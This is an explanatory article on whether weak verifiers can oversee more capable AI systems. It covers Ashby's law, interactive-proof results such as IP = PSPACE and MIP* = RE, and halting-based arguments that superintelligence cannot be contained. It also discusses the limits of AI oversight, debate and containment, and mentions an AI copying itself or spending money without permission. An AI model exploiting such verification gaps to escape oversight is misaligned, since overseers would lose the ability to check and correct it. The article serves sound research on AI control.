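# AI tasks and actions that admit no efficient verification protocol

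## Ashby's law, human oversight and the reply from cheap checking

A verification protocol is a fixed set of rules under which a weak party, the verifier, questions a strong, untrusted party, the prover, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claims. In AI oversight, the verifier is a person or a program that needs little compute, and the prover is usually an AI system. A protocol is worth having when it takes the verifier far less effort than redoing the work. Some kinds of work have such protocols, while others have none, or none that anyone has found.

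Ashby's law of requisite variety is a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It holds that a regulator needs enough distinct responses to counter the disturbances it faces. Several writers on AI safety infer from it that people cannot oversee systems more capable than themselves. The usual reply is that a weak checker can verify work it could not have produced.

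### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) presents the law as a game with two players and a table of outcomes. D, the source of disturbance, moves first and chooses a row. R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column, trying to keep the outcome in the cell where they meet on target. In a water bath with a thermostat, for example, the rows are cold draughts and additions of cold water, the columns are the heater settings, and the outcome is the temperature.

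Nothing general follows about R's chances if the table can hold any outcomes, so Ashby assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice. This means that if R gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ. The law then follows by counting. An outcome appears at most once in each column, so in a table with c columns R can use it to cover at most c rows. If the table has r rows, R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c.

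Suppose one of sixteen disturbances pushes a pointer from zero to a whole-number position from 0 to 15. The regulator R can pull the pointer back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps. The same pull leaves two different pushes at two different positions, so the assumption holds. R's best policy is to pull the pointer back to the nearest multiple of four at or below its position, which leaves it at 0, 4, 8 or 12. No policy can leave fewer than four outcomes, the number of disturbances divided by the number of pulls. To bring the pointer back to zero every time, R would need sixteen different pulls.

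Ashby mostly measures variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, measured in bits. Sixteen disturbances have a variety of 4 bits and four responses have 2, so the outcomes have at least 4 − 2 = 2 bits, which is again four possibilities. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety".

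The bound weakens when the surroundings absorb some of the disturbance by themselves. If each outcome can occur k times in a column, the formula becomes V(O) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R). Suppose the pointer is so stiff that it moves one notch for every four units of push. Then k is 4 and the bound drops to 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 bits, so R's four pulls are enough to return the pointer to zero every time. The same term appears as "buffering" in *The Law of Requisite Variety* on the Principia Cybernetica website. Ashby's example is the tortoise, whose shell reduces all kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing. He contrasts it with a fencer without armour, who must watch and parry every thrust.

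The bound also concerns only the number of outcomes, and regulation seldom requires a single outcome. A water bath, for example, may be allowed any temperature between 36 and 37 degrees. If 0, 4, 8 and 12 are all acceptable positions for the pointer, four pulls are enough.

A regulator can fail for lack of information as well as for lack of responses, because its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Ashby sets an exercise about a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million bits in all. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the enemy's variety. The general issues orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits, so even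 with perfect reports he could not have complete control, however talented he was.

### The objection to human oversight

Ashby's law becomes an argument against oversight if D is an AI system and R is its human overseer. If the system can act in more ways than the overseer can respond to, some of the variety in its behaviour reaches the outcome.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, uses the law as part of his evidence that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He also cites the good regulator theorem, which Ashby proved with Roger Conant. According to the theorem, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the thing it regulates. But "people can't model superintelligent systems", Yampolskiy writes, so they lack something that control requires. He also quotes a passage in which Ashby extends the law to thought.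 A person taking an intelligence test must pick the right answer from a set of possible ones, which is R's task in the game, so human intelligence is subject to the same limit as any other regulator. Yampolskiy doesn't think that designers can solve the problem by restricting what the AI may do. He argues that an AI must be able to create new knowledge to behave safely in an open world, and that limiting its creative output would remove the variety that safety requires.

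*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies the law to the fleets of AI agents that companies now run. Telukunta and colleagues argue that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy, while human cognitive variety stays fixed. They conclude that "unaided human oversight fails mathematically, not managerially", but this applies only to oversight without aids. Real oversight, they argue, requires human variety multiplied by a gain G to at least equal the agents' variety at its peak. G represents everything that extends a supervisor's attention: automatic triage, summaries, escalation of exceptions and supervision with the help of other AI. They therefore treat the law as a specification that engineers can meet, whereas Yampolskiy treats it as evidence that engineers cannot.

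The disturbance can also come from an AI that no one is trying to supervise. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) consider how AI affects the surroundings in which human institutions work. A company that can deal with one complaint may fail when a thousand arrive together. Courts now face fake evidence that takes far less effort to make than to expose, and scientific archives face large numbers of poor papers. Chin and colleagues warn that, in an extreme case, the variety AI adds could be "completely beyond the capacity of any human systems".

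### A law or a tautology

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology", meaning a statement true by its form alone and only within narrow bounds. He argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth overlook a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design a controller. He accepts it as one strategy among others for certain control situations.

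Ashby would have agreed with the first half of Dewhurst's criticism. He writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. A theorem can still be important, and the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes the law as "a very simple theorem of information theory" with "truly profound consequences". The part of Dewhurst's criticism that remains open concerns scope. A theorem about tables applies to human oversight only if oversight can be represented by a table of the right kind, and somebody has to show that it can.

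Telukunta and colleagues also write their condition in terms of entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. The entropy of the oversight system must be at least the entropy of the agents' behaviour minus the uncertainty about that behaviour that remains once the oversight system's state is known. That difference is the information the overseer's state carries about the agents' behaviour, and no variable can carry more information than its own entropy. Every overseer therefore meets the condition, even one that ignores the agents. Only the other inequality, which includes the gain G, can distinguish good oversight from bad.

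The assumption about repeated outcomes also needs care. An AI system can word a correct email in thousands of ways that make no difference to the recipient. In Ashby's terms, k is then very large, and an overseer has to answer much less variety than the system can produce. The objection therefore depends on how many differences in the system's behavior lead, under the same human response, to differences that people care about, and a count of everything the system might do is not enough to establish it.

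### The reply from cheap checking

If the overseer can only accept or reject, and rejection means that nothing happens, the "reject" column of the table holds the same outcome in every row, whatever the AI proposes. Ashby's assumption rules this out, so his bound does not apply. An overseer with one bit of variety can stop any number of bad proposals, however ingenious, as long as the system waits for the verdict and doing nothing is tolerable.

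Rejecting everything would make the AI useless, so the overseer has to accept the good proposals and reject the bad ones. The difficulty then lies in working out which response is right, rather than in having enough responses available. The reply from cheap checking is that this can take little effort even when the proposal was hard to produce.

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. To find the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, someone who tries the primes in order from 2 makes 22 failed divisions before reaching 83, which goes in 97 times. Someone given the answer "83 and 97" can check it with one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. No published method can factor the product of two primes of about 300 digits each on ordinary computers in any practical time, but a laptop can multiply the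 two primes in a fraction of a second.

The checker in this example does not need to know how the prover found the factors. The prover may have used a new algorithm or guessed, and may be dishonest, but a wrong pair of numbers always gives a wrong product. This also answers Yampolskiy's use of the good regulator theorem, at least for tasks like factoring, because the checker needs a model of multiplication but not of the prover.

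### Proof systems and complexity classes

In theoretical computer science, a protocol for such a check has completeness if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It has soundness if the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever a dishonest prover does. A trustworthy check needs both, since a verifier could achieve completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. The factoring check never accepts a false claim. Other protocols let the verifier make random choices and allow a small chance of error, which repetition reduces. If a false claim passes one run with probability at most one half, it passes twenty independent runs with probability less than one in a million.

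A protocol is efficient if it takes the verifier far less time, or far fewer questions, than doing the task itself. Sometimes the verifier or the prover must also consult an oracle, a source of answers that they can question but not inspect. Oracles are abstract in theory, but in practice an oracle may be a human judge, a laboratory test or the web.

How hard a task is depends on how the cost grows with the size n of the input. Polynomial growth means that the cost stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential growth is of the kind of 2ⁿ. At n = 100 the first comes to a million steps and the second to about 10³⁰, more than any computer will ever perform. Five classes of yes-or-no problems, each of which contains the one before it, mark out the territory:

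- P holds the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime.
- NP holds the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as whether a number has a factor below a given limit.
- PSPACE holds the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially, however long it runs.
- EXP holds the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as who wins from a given position in chess on a board of n by n squares.
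- NEXP holds the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

NP captures the simplest form of the reply from cheap checking, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier reads it and decides. It is unknown whether P and NP differ, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The reply depends on neither, because it requires only that the check be easy, and multiplying the factors is easy however hard they are to find. A verifier that can ask questions and make random choices can go well beyond NP, though there is still a limit to what it can check.

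### What the reply needs

Chin and colleagues give examples that, unlike factoring, are harder to check than to produce. A forged document takes minutes to make and may take an expert days to expose. They also cite Brandolini's law, an adage that refuting nonsense takes about ten times the effort of producing it. Whether checking takes little effort therefore depends on the claim. Four conditions determine this, and factoring meets all of them.

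The claim must be precise enough to test. A verifier can check "83 times 97 is 8,051" as stated. "This reorganisation will make the company healthier" could mean many things, and a prover who can choose the meaning afterwards is hard to refute.

The evidence must also arrive before anyone relies on the claim. The factors come with the claim, but the decisive evidence for a forecast about a bridge's condition in forty years comes long after somebody has had to approve the design.

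Then the prover must be able to supply that evidence, which takes more than being right. A chess program may correctly judge that a position is lost and yet have no argument short enough for a person to follow. Completeness fails in this case because the claim is true and the prover is honest, but the verifier still has no good reason to accept.

Finally, there must be a correct answer that does not depend on who checks it, such as the product of 83 and 97. Whether one poem is better than another may depend on the reader. If no answer is correct apart from readers' verdicts, then no claim about which poem is better is false in the sense that soundness requires.

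## Which computations a weak verifier can check

A verifier that only reads a written proof can check the problems in NP. In the 1980s computer scientists also let the verifier question the prover over many rounds and choose the questions at random. In the standard definition of such an interactive proof, given in *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (Bharti, 2026), the verifier works in polynomial time and the prover has unlimited computing power. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3 (completeness), and no prover may convince it of a false claim with probability above 1/3 (soundness).

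The verifier's random choices are essential. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary proof, and the verifier could check only problems in NP. With random questions, the verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE, including many that nobody knows how to solve in less than exponential time. This theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs.

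### The sum-check protocol

The main tool behind the theorem is a protocol for checking a long sum. Take a polynomial in three variables, none of which has an exponent above 2:

g(x, y, z) = 2x²y + y²z + 3xz² + 1

A prover claims that the values of g at the eight points where every variable is 0 or 1 add up to 20. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 matters. These remainders form a field of 101 elements, where the usual rules of algebra hold, including division by anything except zero.

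The verifier could add up the eight values itself, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The protocol removes one variable per round instead:

1. The prover sends s₁(x) = 4x² + 6x + 5, supposedly the sum of g over the four settings of y and z. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 5 + 15 = 20. It then picks a random element of the field, say 10, and computes s₁(10) = 465, which is 61 modulo 101. The prover must now defend the claim that the four values of g(10, y, z) add up to 61.
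2. The prover sends s₂(y) = y² + 97y + 32, supposedly the sum of g(10, y, z) over z = 0 and z = 1. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 162, which is 61 as required. It picks 7 and computes s₂(7) = 760, or 53.
3. The prover sends s₃(z) = 30z² + 49z + 88, supposedly equal to g(10, 7, z). The verifier checks that s₃(0) + s₃(1) = 255, or 53. It picks 5 and computes s₃(5) = 1,083, or 73.

Finally the verifier works out g(10, 7, 5) for itself. The value is 2,396, which is also 73 modulo 101, so it accepts.

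Now suppose that the prover claims a total of 21. The true s₁ would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 3x² + 8x + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 21. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, because their difference has at most two roots. This false polynomial agrees with the true one at 0 and 2. If the verifier picks 0 or 2, the remaining claim is true and the prover can finish honestly. Any other choice leaves the prover with a new false claim. If the verifier picks 10, for example, the prover has to defend a sum of 82 when the true sum is 61.

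A cheating prover therefore has at most a 2/101 chance of escaping detection in each round, and at most a 6/101 chance, or about 6 percent, over the three rounds. With five independent runs, the chance of escaping detection in all of them falls below one in a million.

With 100 variables there are 100 rounds. The verifier handles 300 coefficients and evaluates g once, while the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The bound on the probability that cheating succeeds becomes 200 divided by the size of the field. The field therefore has to be larger, but more than 200 million elements is enough to keep the probability below one in a million.

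### From sums to every problem in PSPACE

To cover all of PSPACE, the protocol has to handle statements such as "there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that this formula is true", where each variable is true or false. Deciding whether such a statement is true is like deciding whether a player can force a win in a game. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into such a statement in polynomial time.

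In the translation into algebra, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes xy. "For every x" becomes the product ab, where a and b are the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" becomes a + b − ab.

Each multiplication can double the degree of the polynomial, so after 50 of them the prover might have to send 2⁵⁰ coefficients. Alexander Shen's solution is to add rounds that replace x² with x. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, this doesn't change the polynomial at the points that matter. *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (Liu, 2026) describes the resulting protocol. Every message is a polynomial of degree at most 2, so a false claim survives a round with probability at most 2 divided by the field size, as in the example. The number of rounds grows roughly with the square of the formula's length.

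### Why one prover reaches no further

Better questions or a more intelligent prover cannot let a verifier check problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can compute the best possible prover's chance of convincing the verifier.

The possible conversations form a tree. Each complete conversation counts as 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. Where the verifier speaks, the tree branches over the verifier's random choices, and the chance of acceptance is the average over the branches. Where the prover speaks, the best prover takes the branch with the highest chance. Alternating averages and maxima from the ends of the tree back to the start gives the best prover's chance of success.

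The machine can evaluate the tree without storing all of it. A conversation of ten messages with ten bits each can go in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, but a machine that explores one branch at a time needs only one running average or maximum for each message, ten in all, and can reuse the memory for the next branch. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. The claim is true if the result is at least 2/3 and false if it is at most 1/3, so the machine has solved the problem without a prover. Every problem with an interactive proof is therefore in PSPACE.

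The argument already holds for a prover with unlimited intelligence, and Bharti extends it to unfamiliar physics. If the messages are classical, such as text, the verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE under any physical theory that meets a few basic assumptions, even one that allows stronger correlations than quantum mechanics does.

### Several provers

A verifier can check more computations by questioning several provers who cannot communicate with one another. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) recalls proving with László Babai and Carsten Lund that the class of problems checkable this way, MIP, equals NEXP.

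A problem in NEXP may have solutions far too long for the verifier to read, so the verifier can only ask about a few parts of a solution. A single dishonest prover could make up each answer to fit the earlier questions. The verifier can guard against this by using two provers that cannot communicate. It asks one prover a series of questions and asks the other a single question chosen at random from that series. The second prover doesn't know the rest of the series, so the answers agree reliably only if both provers follow the same fixed table of answers.

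The verifier must then find errors in a table while reading only a few of its entries. An honest prover encodes the solution as the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point of a large field, so a few random samples can reveal a mistake anywhere in the solution.

The theorem lets the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of the same AI model could serve as provers even though they share all their training. They must not share information about the questions once questioning has begun. A proof can simply assume this, but it is harder to ensure for software agents that use the same files and network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is interested in bringing these techniques closer to practice, and its *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as an open problem whether they can improve debate, in which two AI systems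 argue before a weaker judge.

Isolated provers can prove even more to a verifier if they share entangled particles. Measurements on these particles give correlated results at any distance, though the particles cannot carry a message. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that verifiers can then check every problem in RE, a result known as MIP* = RE. RE is the class of problems for which a computer can confirm each "yes" answer after some finite time, however long. It includes the problem of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve in every case.

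Entanglement can help provers coordinate to cheat, but it also lets the verifier check longer computations. The verifier can test whether the provers hold a particular entangled state, then have them measure it to produce questions far longer than any it could write itself. This compresses a long protocol into a short one, and Ji and colleagues repeated the compression to reach computations of unlimited length. The honest provers need unlimited computing time and as much entanglement as the protocol requires, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle but does not provide a design for an oversight system.

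### Problems outside each class

In each setting, there are some problems whose answers the verifier cannot check. This is proven for some of them and depends on a conjecture about complexity classes for others.

| Setting | Problems the verifier can check | A problem outside | Status of the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE | Who wins from a given position in n-by-n chess | Holds if EXP differs from PSPACE |
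| One prover | PSPACE | Whether two regular expressions with squaring match the same strings | Theorem |
| Isolated provers | NEXP | Whether a statement about adding whole numbers is true | Theorem |
| Isolated provers sharing entanglement | RE | Whether a program runs forever | Theorem |

In n-by-n chess, each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements. A computer can determine who is winning in exponential time by listing them all and working backwards from the checkmates. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that every problem in EXP translates into a position in this game. If one prover could always convince a weak verifier of which side is winning, EXP would equal PSPACE. Most theorists think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

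Best play can last for exponentially many moves, so a search of the game tree may not fit in polynomial memory. If a rule ended every game after a polynomial number of moves, the search would fit and one prover would be enough. With or without such a rule, a verifier can check the winner by questioning two isolated provers, because NEXP contains EXP. A result about growing n does not apply to the ordinary 8 by 8 board, which is a single finite case.

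The exclusions in the table's second and third rows rest on hierarchy theorems, which show that a machine with much more time or memory can solve more problems. The proof for memory constructs a machine, D, that takes the text of a program, runs the program on that text within some memory limit, and gives the opposite answer. D needs more memory than the limit to do this. If a program within the limit solved the same problem as D, then when given its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

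The hierarchy theorem for memory implies that PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. The hardest problems in EXPSPACE (the EXPSPACE-complete problems) therefore have no one-prover protocol. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer found a natural example in 1972: deciding whether two regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, match the same strings when the notation includes a symbol for doubling a pattern. A verifier could check the answer by questioning isolated provers only if NEXP equalled EXPSPACE, which is unlikely but not disproved.

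Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, also has no efficient verification protocol, even with isolated provers. It can express statements such as "every number is either the double of some number or one more than such a double". Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that deciding a statement of length n can take time on the order of 2^(2^(cn)) for some constant c, even for a machine that can guess a proof and only has to check it. This doubly exponential time exceeds what NEXP allows.

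Hierarchy theorems compare more time with less time, or more memory with less memory. They do not settle how much time a given amount of memory can replace, so PSPACE and EXP might still be equal. For the same reason, it is only conjectured that isolated provers have an advantage over a single prover. Fortnow describes MIP = NEXP as strong evidence for that advantage because theorists believe that PSPACE and NEXP differ.

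None of these examples resembles the work that people want from AI. In its agenda, AISI asks for problems that do resemble this work and on which a prover-verifier system provably cannot guarantee safety.

### What the honest prover has to compute

These theorems place no limit on the prover's effort. In a sum-check with 100 variables, the honest prover's first message summarises 2¹⁰⁰ values of the polynomial. No AI system can add them up one by one, and for most polynomials that encode hard problems, nobody knows a feasible shortcut. Knowing the answer to the original problem doesn't help much. In the example, the verifier asked about g at x = 10 and y = 7, although the variables in a logical formula can only be 0 or 1. A system that judges very well which player is winning can't necessarily compute the polynomial's value at a point that corresponds to no move or position.

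In a doubly efficient proof, the honest prover does at most polynomially more work than the computation itself requires, and the verifier does far less. An early example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's check for matrix multiplication. The prover multiplies two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and sends the product C, doing no work beyond the multiplication itself. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least one half. At n = 1,000, the check takes about 3 million multiplications, while the standard method for computing C takes a billion.

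How much work a verifier saves by checking an answer instead of computing it depends on how fast the answer can be computed. Fortnow lists, among the results OpenAI released in October 2026, a method for multiplying n × n matrices in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^2.25. For very large matrices, this narrows the gap between multiplying and checking, which takes on the order of n² steps.

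Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum built a more general protocol in 2008 for computations that divide into many parallel steps. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum built another for polynomial-time computations that use little memory.

The restriction on memory comes from the same argument that limits one-prover proofs to PSPACE. A verifier that runs for t steps can exchange at most t bits with the prover. A machine with about t² bits of memory can compute the best prover's chance of convincing that verifier, and so solve the problem without a prover. A long computation that needs a large memory therefore has no quick one-prover check. Cryptography can remove this limit, but the check is then sound only against provers who cannot break the cryptography.

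### Hard problems with easy instances

A problem lies outside a class if no protocol works for all its instances, but many individual instances may still have short proofs. For example, in an n-by-n chess position where White can force checkmate in two moves, the prover names the first move, and the verifier tries every reply and every second move by White. The number of possibilities grows only polynomially with n, so this check is efficient, even though checking n-by-n chess positions in general is not.

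Some statements in Presburger arithmetic are also easy to prove. For example, the statement that every number is even or odd has a proof of a few lines. Fischer and Rabin's theorem guarantees only that, at every sufficiently large length, some statement is extremely hard to decide. The theorem also applies to proof length, so some true statements have only proofs that are too long for anyone to write down.

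No algorithm can decide every mathematical statement, yet AI systems have been finding proofs rapidly. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but the AI solved fewer than one in ten of the problems OpenAI had given it.

A verifier can choose to accept only claims that come with a proof short enough to check. This rule is sound for every instance, however hard the general problem is, but it is incomplete because the verifier turns away true claims whose proofs are too long or that the prover cannot find. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often such claims come up in the work at hand, which worst-case theorems do not address.

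### What changed in 2026

Several results from late 2026 changed what theorists know about the gap between solving a problem and checking a solution. The most dramatic concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Checking proposed values takes one pass through the list. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that deciding whether such values exist takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero, a claim known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

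OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so checking the refutation itself takes little computation.

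Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's algorithm a running time whose exponent is proportional to n · log log n / √(log n) instead of n. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, the exponent is still 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and falls to 0.13n only for about 2^10,000. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the family of methods that includes Anthropic's algorithm gains nothing below about 2^6,000 variables. Both thresholds far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 2²⁶⁶.

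The theoretical damage is greater, because researchers had used ETH to derive lower bounds for hundreds of other problems, such as finding a clique, a group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Those bounds may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of them in a slightly weaker form from the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. ETH implied that finding a round trip through all n points of a planar network took time exponential in √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, or any other power of n below one half.

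The hierarchy theorems, IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP and MIP* = RE do not depend on ETH, so its refutation does not change which problems these protocols can verify. It does remove ETH-based estimates of how much easier checking is than solving, mostly for problems in NP. P versus NP also remains open, as Fortnow (2026) notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland*. He predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the programs people use to solve 3-SAT in practice.

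Another result strengthened the case for a gap. The permanent of a square table of numbers adds up the same products as the determinant, but without the minus signs. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed around 1990 that a polynomial-time verifier can check the permanent's value by questioning a prover. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute it, which had previously been a conjecture. The proofs cover only procedures built from these operations, and the bound they establish is well below exponential.

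Quantum interactive proofs, in which the parties exchange quantum particles, also cover exactly PSPACE. Theorists had known since 2000 that three messages are enough, and Liu's theorem, QIP(2) = PSPACE, shows that two are enough for the same problems. The verifier sends halves of entangled pairs and the prover replies once. If the parties exchange ordinary text instead, any fixed number of messages gives a class that equals PSPACE only if the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes built on NP, collapses. Most theorists doubt that it does, so a verifier who questions an AI system in text should expect the number of rounds to grow with the size of the problem.

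## Claims about everything a program will ever do

Many safety claims about an AI system have the form "this system will never do X", where X might be spending money without permission or copying itself to another computer. If the system runs without a time limit, watching it can't confirm the claim, because it could still do X at a later step. A result Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no other method can confirm such claims for every program either.

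### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether any given program halts on any given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p halts on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever".

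When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H outputs that D halts, and halts if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists. The hierarchy theorems use the same trick with a limit on memory or time.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to safety. It considers a program that runs p on an input x, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. This program does harm exactly when p halts on x. A method that could decide for every program whether it will do harm could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

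Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version in 1953, which applies to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that never produces output lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. For any program p and input x, we can build a new program that runs p on x, discards the result and then runs q. If p halts on x, the new program behaves like q and has the property. If p runs forever, the new program never produces output and lacks the property. A method for deciding the property would therefore again decide halting. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

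Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. This matters in practice because the text is sometimes enough to show how a program will behave. A program that contains no instruction for opening a network connection and no means of running new code will never open a connection. A checker that accepts only such programs is sound, but it also rejects programs that contain the instruction and would never execute it.

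### Why "it never halts" has no general proof

A prover can show that a program halts by giving the number of steps it takes, and a verifier with enough time can run the program that far. No such number exists for a program that runs forever. There are still short proofs that some programs never halt. For example, a program without outside input that returns to exactly the same state will repeat the same steps forever.

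No sound proof system contains a proof of non-halting for every program that runs forever. If one did, a computer could decide whether any program halts by alternately running it for one more step and checking the next text in a list of all possible proofs. Eventually the program would stop or the computer would find a proof that it never does, but Turing proved that no algorithm can decide halting for every program.

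The problem of whether a program runs forever is in the class coRE, which means a computer can confirm every "no" answer in finite time. It is not in RE, the class of problems for which a computer can confirm every "yes". Since MIP* = RE, even a verifier who questions provers sharing ordinary entanglement cannot check every "yes" answer to this problem. The claim "This system will never do X" has the same form, because one occurrence of X refutes it but no finite record of good behaviour proves it.

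Researchers have built small examples of both provable and unprovable cases using Turing machines, simple model computers that follow a fixed table of rules and write on an unlimited tape. The number of states measures the size of the table. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove that it does. A stronger set of axioms may prove it, but some other machine will also run forever without the stronger set being able to prove it. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 493-state machine that runs forever, although set theory with an added axiom about very large infinities cannot settle whether it halts.

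Blanchard and colleagues also mention a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. For years nobody knew whether it would halt. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is finite, but it shows that the machine will never halt, however long it runs.

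### Provers with commuting-operator entanglement

A different mathematical model of entanglement would let provers convince a verifier that a program runs forever. In the usual model, each prover measures only its own part of an entangled system. In the commuting-operator model, both provers measure a single shared system, provided the order of their measurements makes no difference. The two models agree for finite systems but not for infinite ones.

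MIPco is the class of problems that a verifier can check with provers of the second kind. *MIPco = coRE* (Lin, 2025) proved that this class equals coRE, as conjectured in *MIP\* = RE*. The verifier can convert any program into a game in which two provers each receive one question and give one answer. The provers can win with certainty if the program runs forever, but they win less than half the time if it halts.

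No computer could play the honest provers in all these games. If finite systems could always win, a computer could confirm that a program runs forever, whenever it does, by searching through finite strategies until it found a winning one. So for some programs, the provers need an infinite system that no finite system can imitate closely enough. Nobody knows whether such a system is physically possible. An experiment could in principle test this, but the known game that separates the two models has on the order of 10²⁰ possible questions and answers, which Lin considers impractical.

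### From arbitrary programs to particular ones

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and that its input might be as complex as the state of the world. Deciding whether the machine will do harm is then as hard as the halting problem, so they conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers do not need a method that works for every program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The response also argues that a system able to run any program will not necessarily do so. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but has reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. Designers could build an AI that does not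 run arbitrary subroutines.

This objection is right about what the theorem proves, but it does not show that anyone can analyse the AI systems companies build. CSER also accepts that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees.

Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate methods, but say that these leave a small positive error rate at best. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, define a verifier that answers either "true" or "don't know". They prove a version of Rice's theorem for it, which says that no such verifier can be sound and also confirm every true claim, unless the claims are trivial. A verifier can still be sound, and so never approve an unsafe program, if it rejects some safe ones. They also prove that finding a correct claim about a program is still strictly harder than checking a given one when there are infinitely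 many possible claims.

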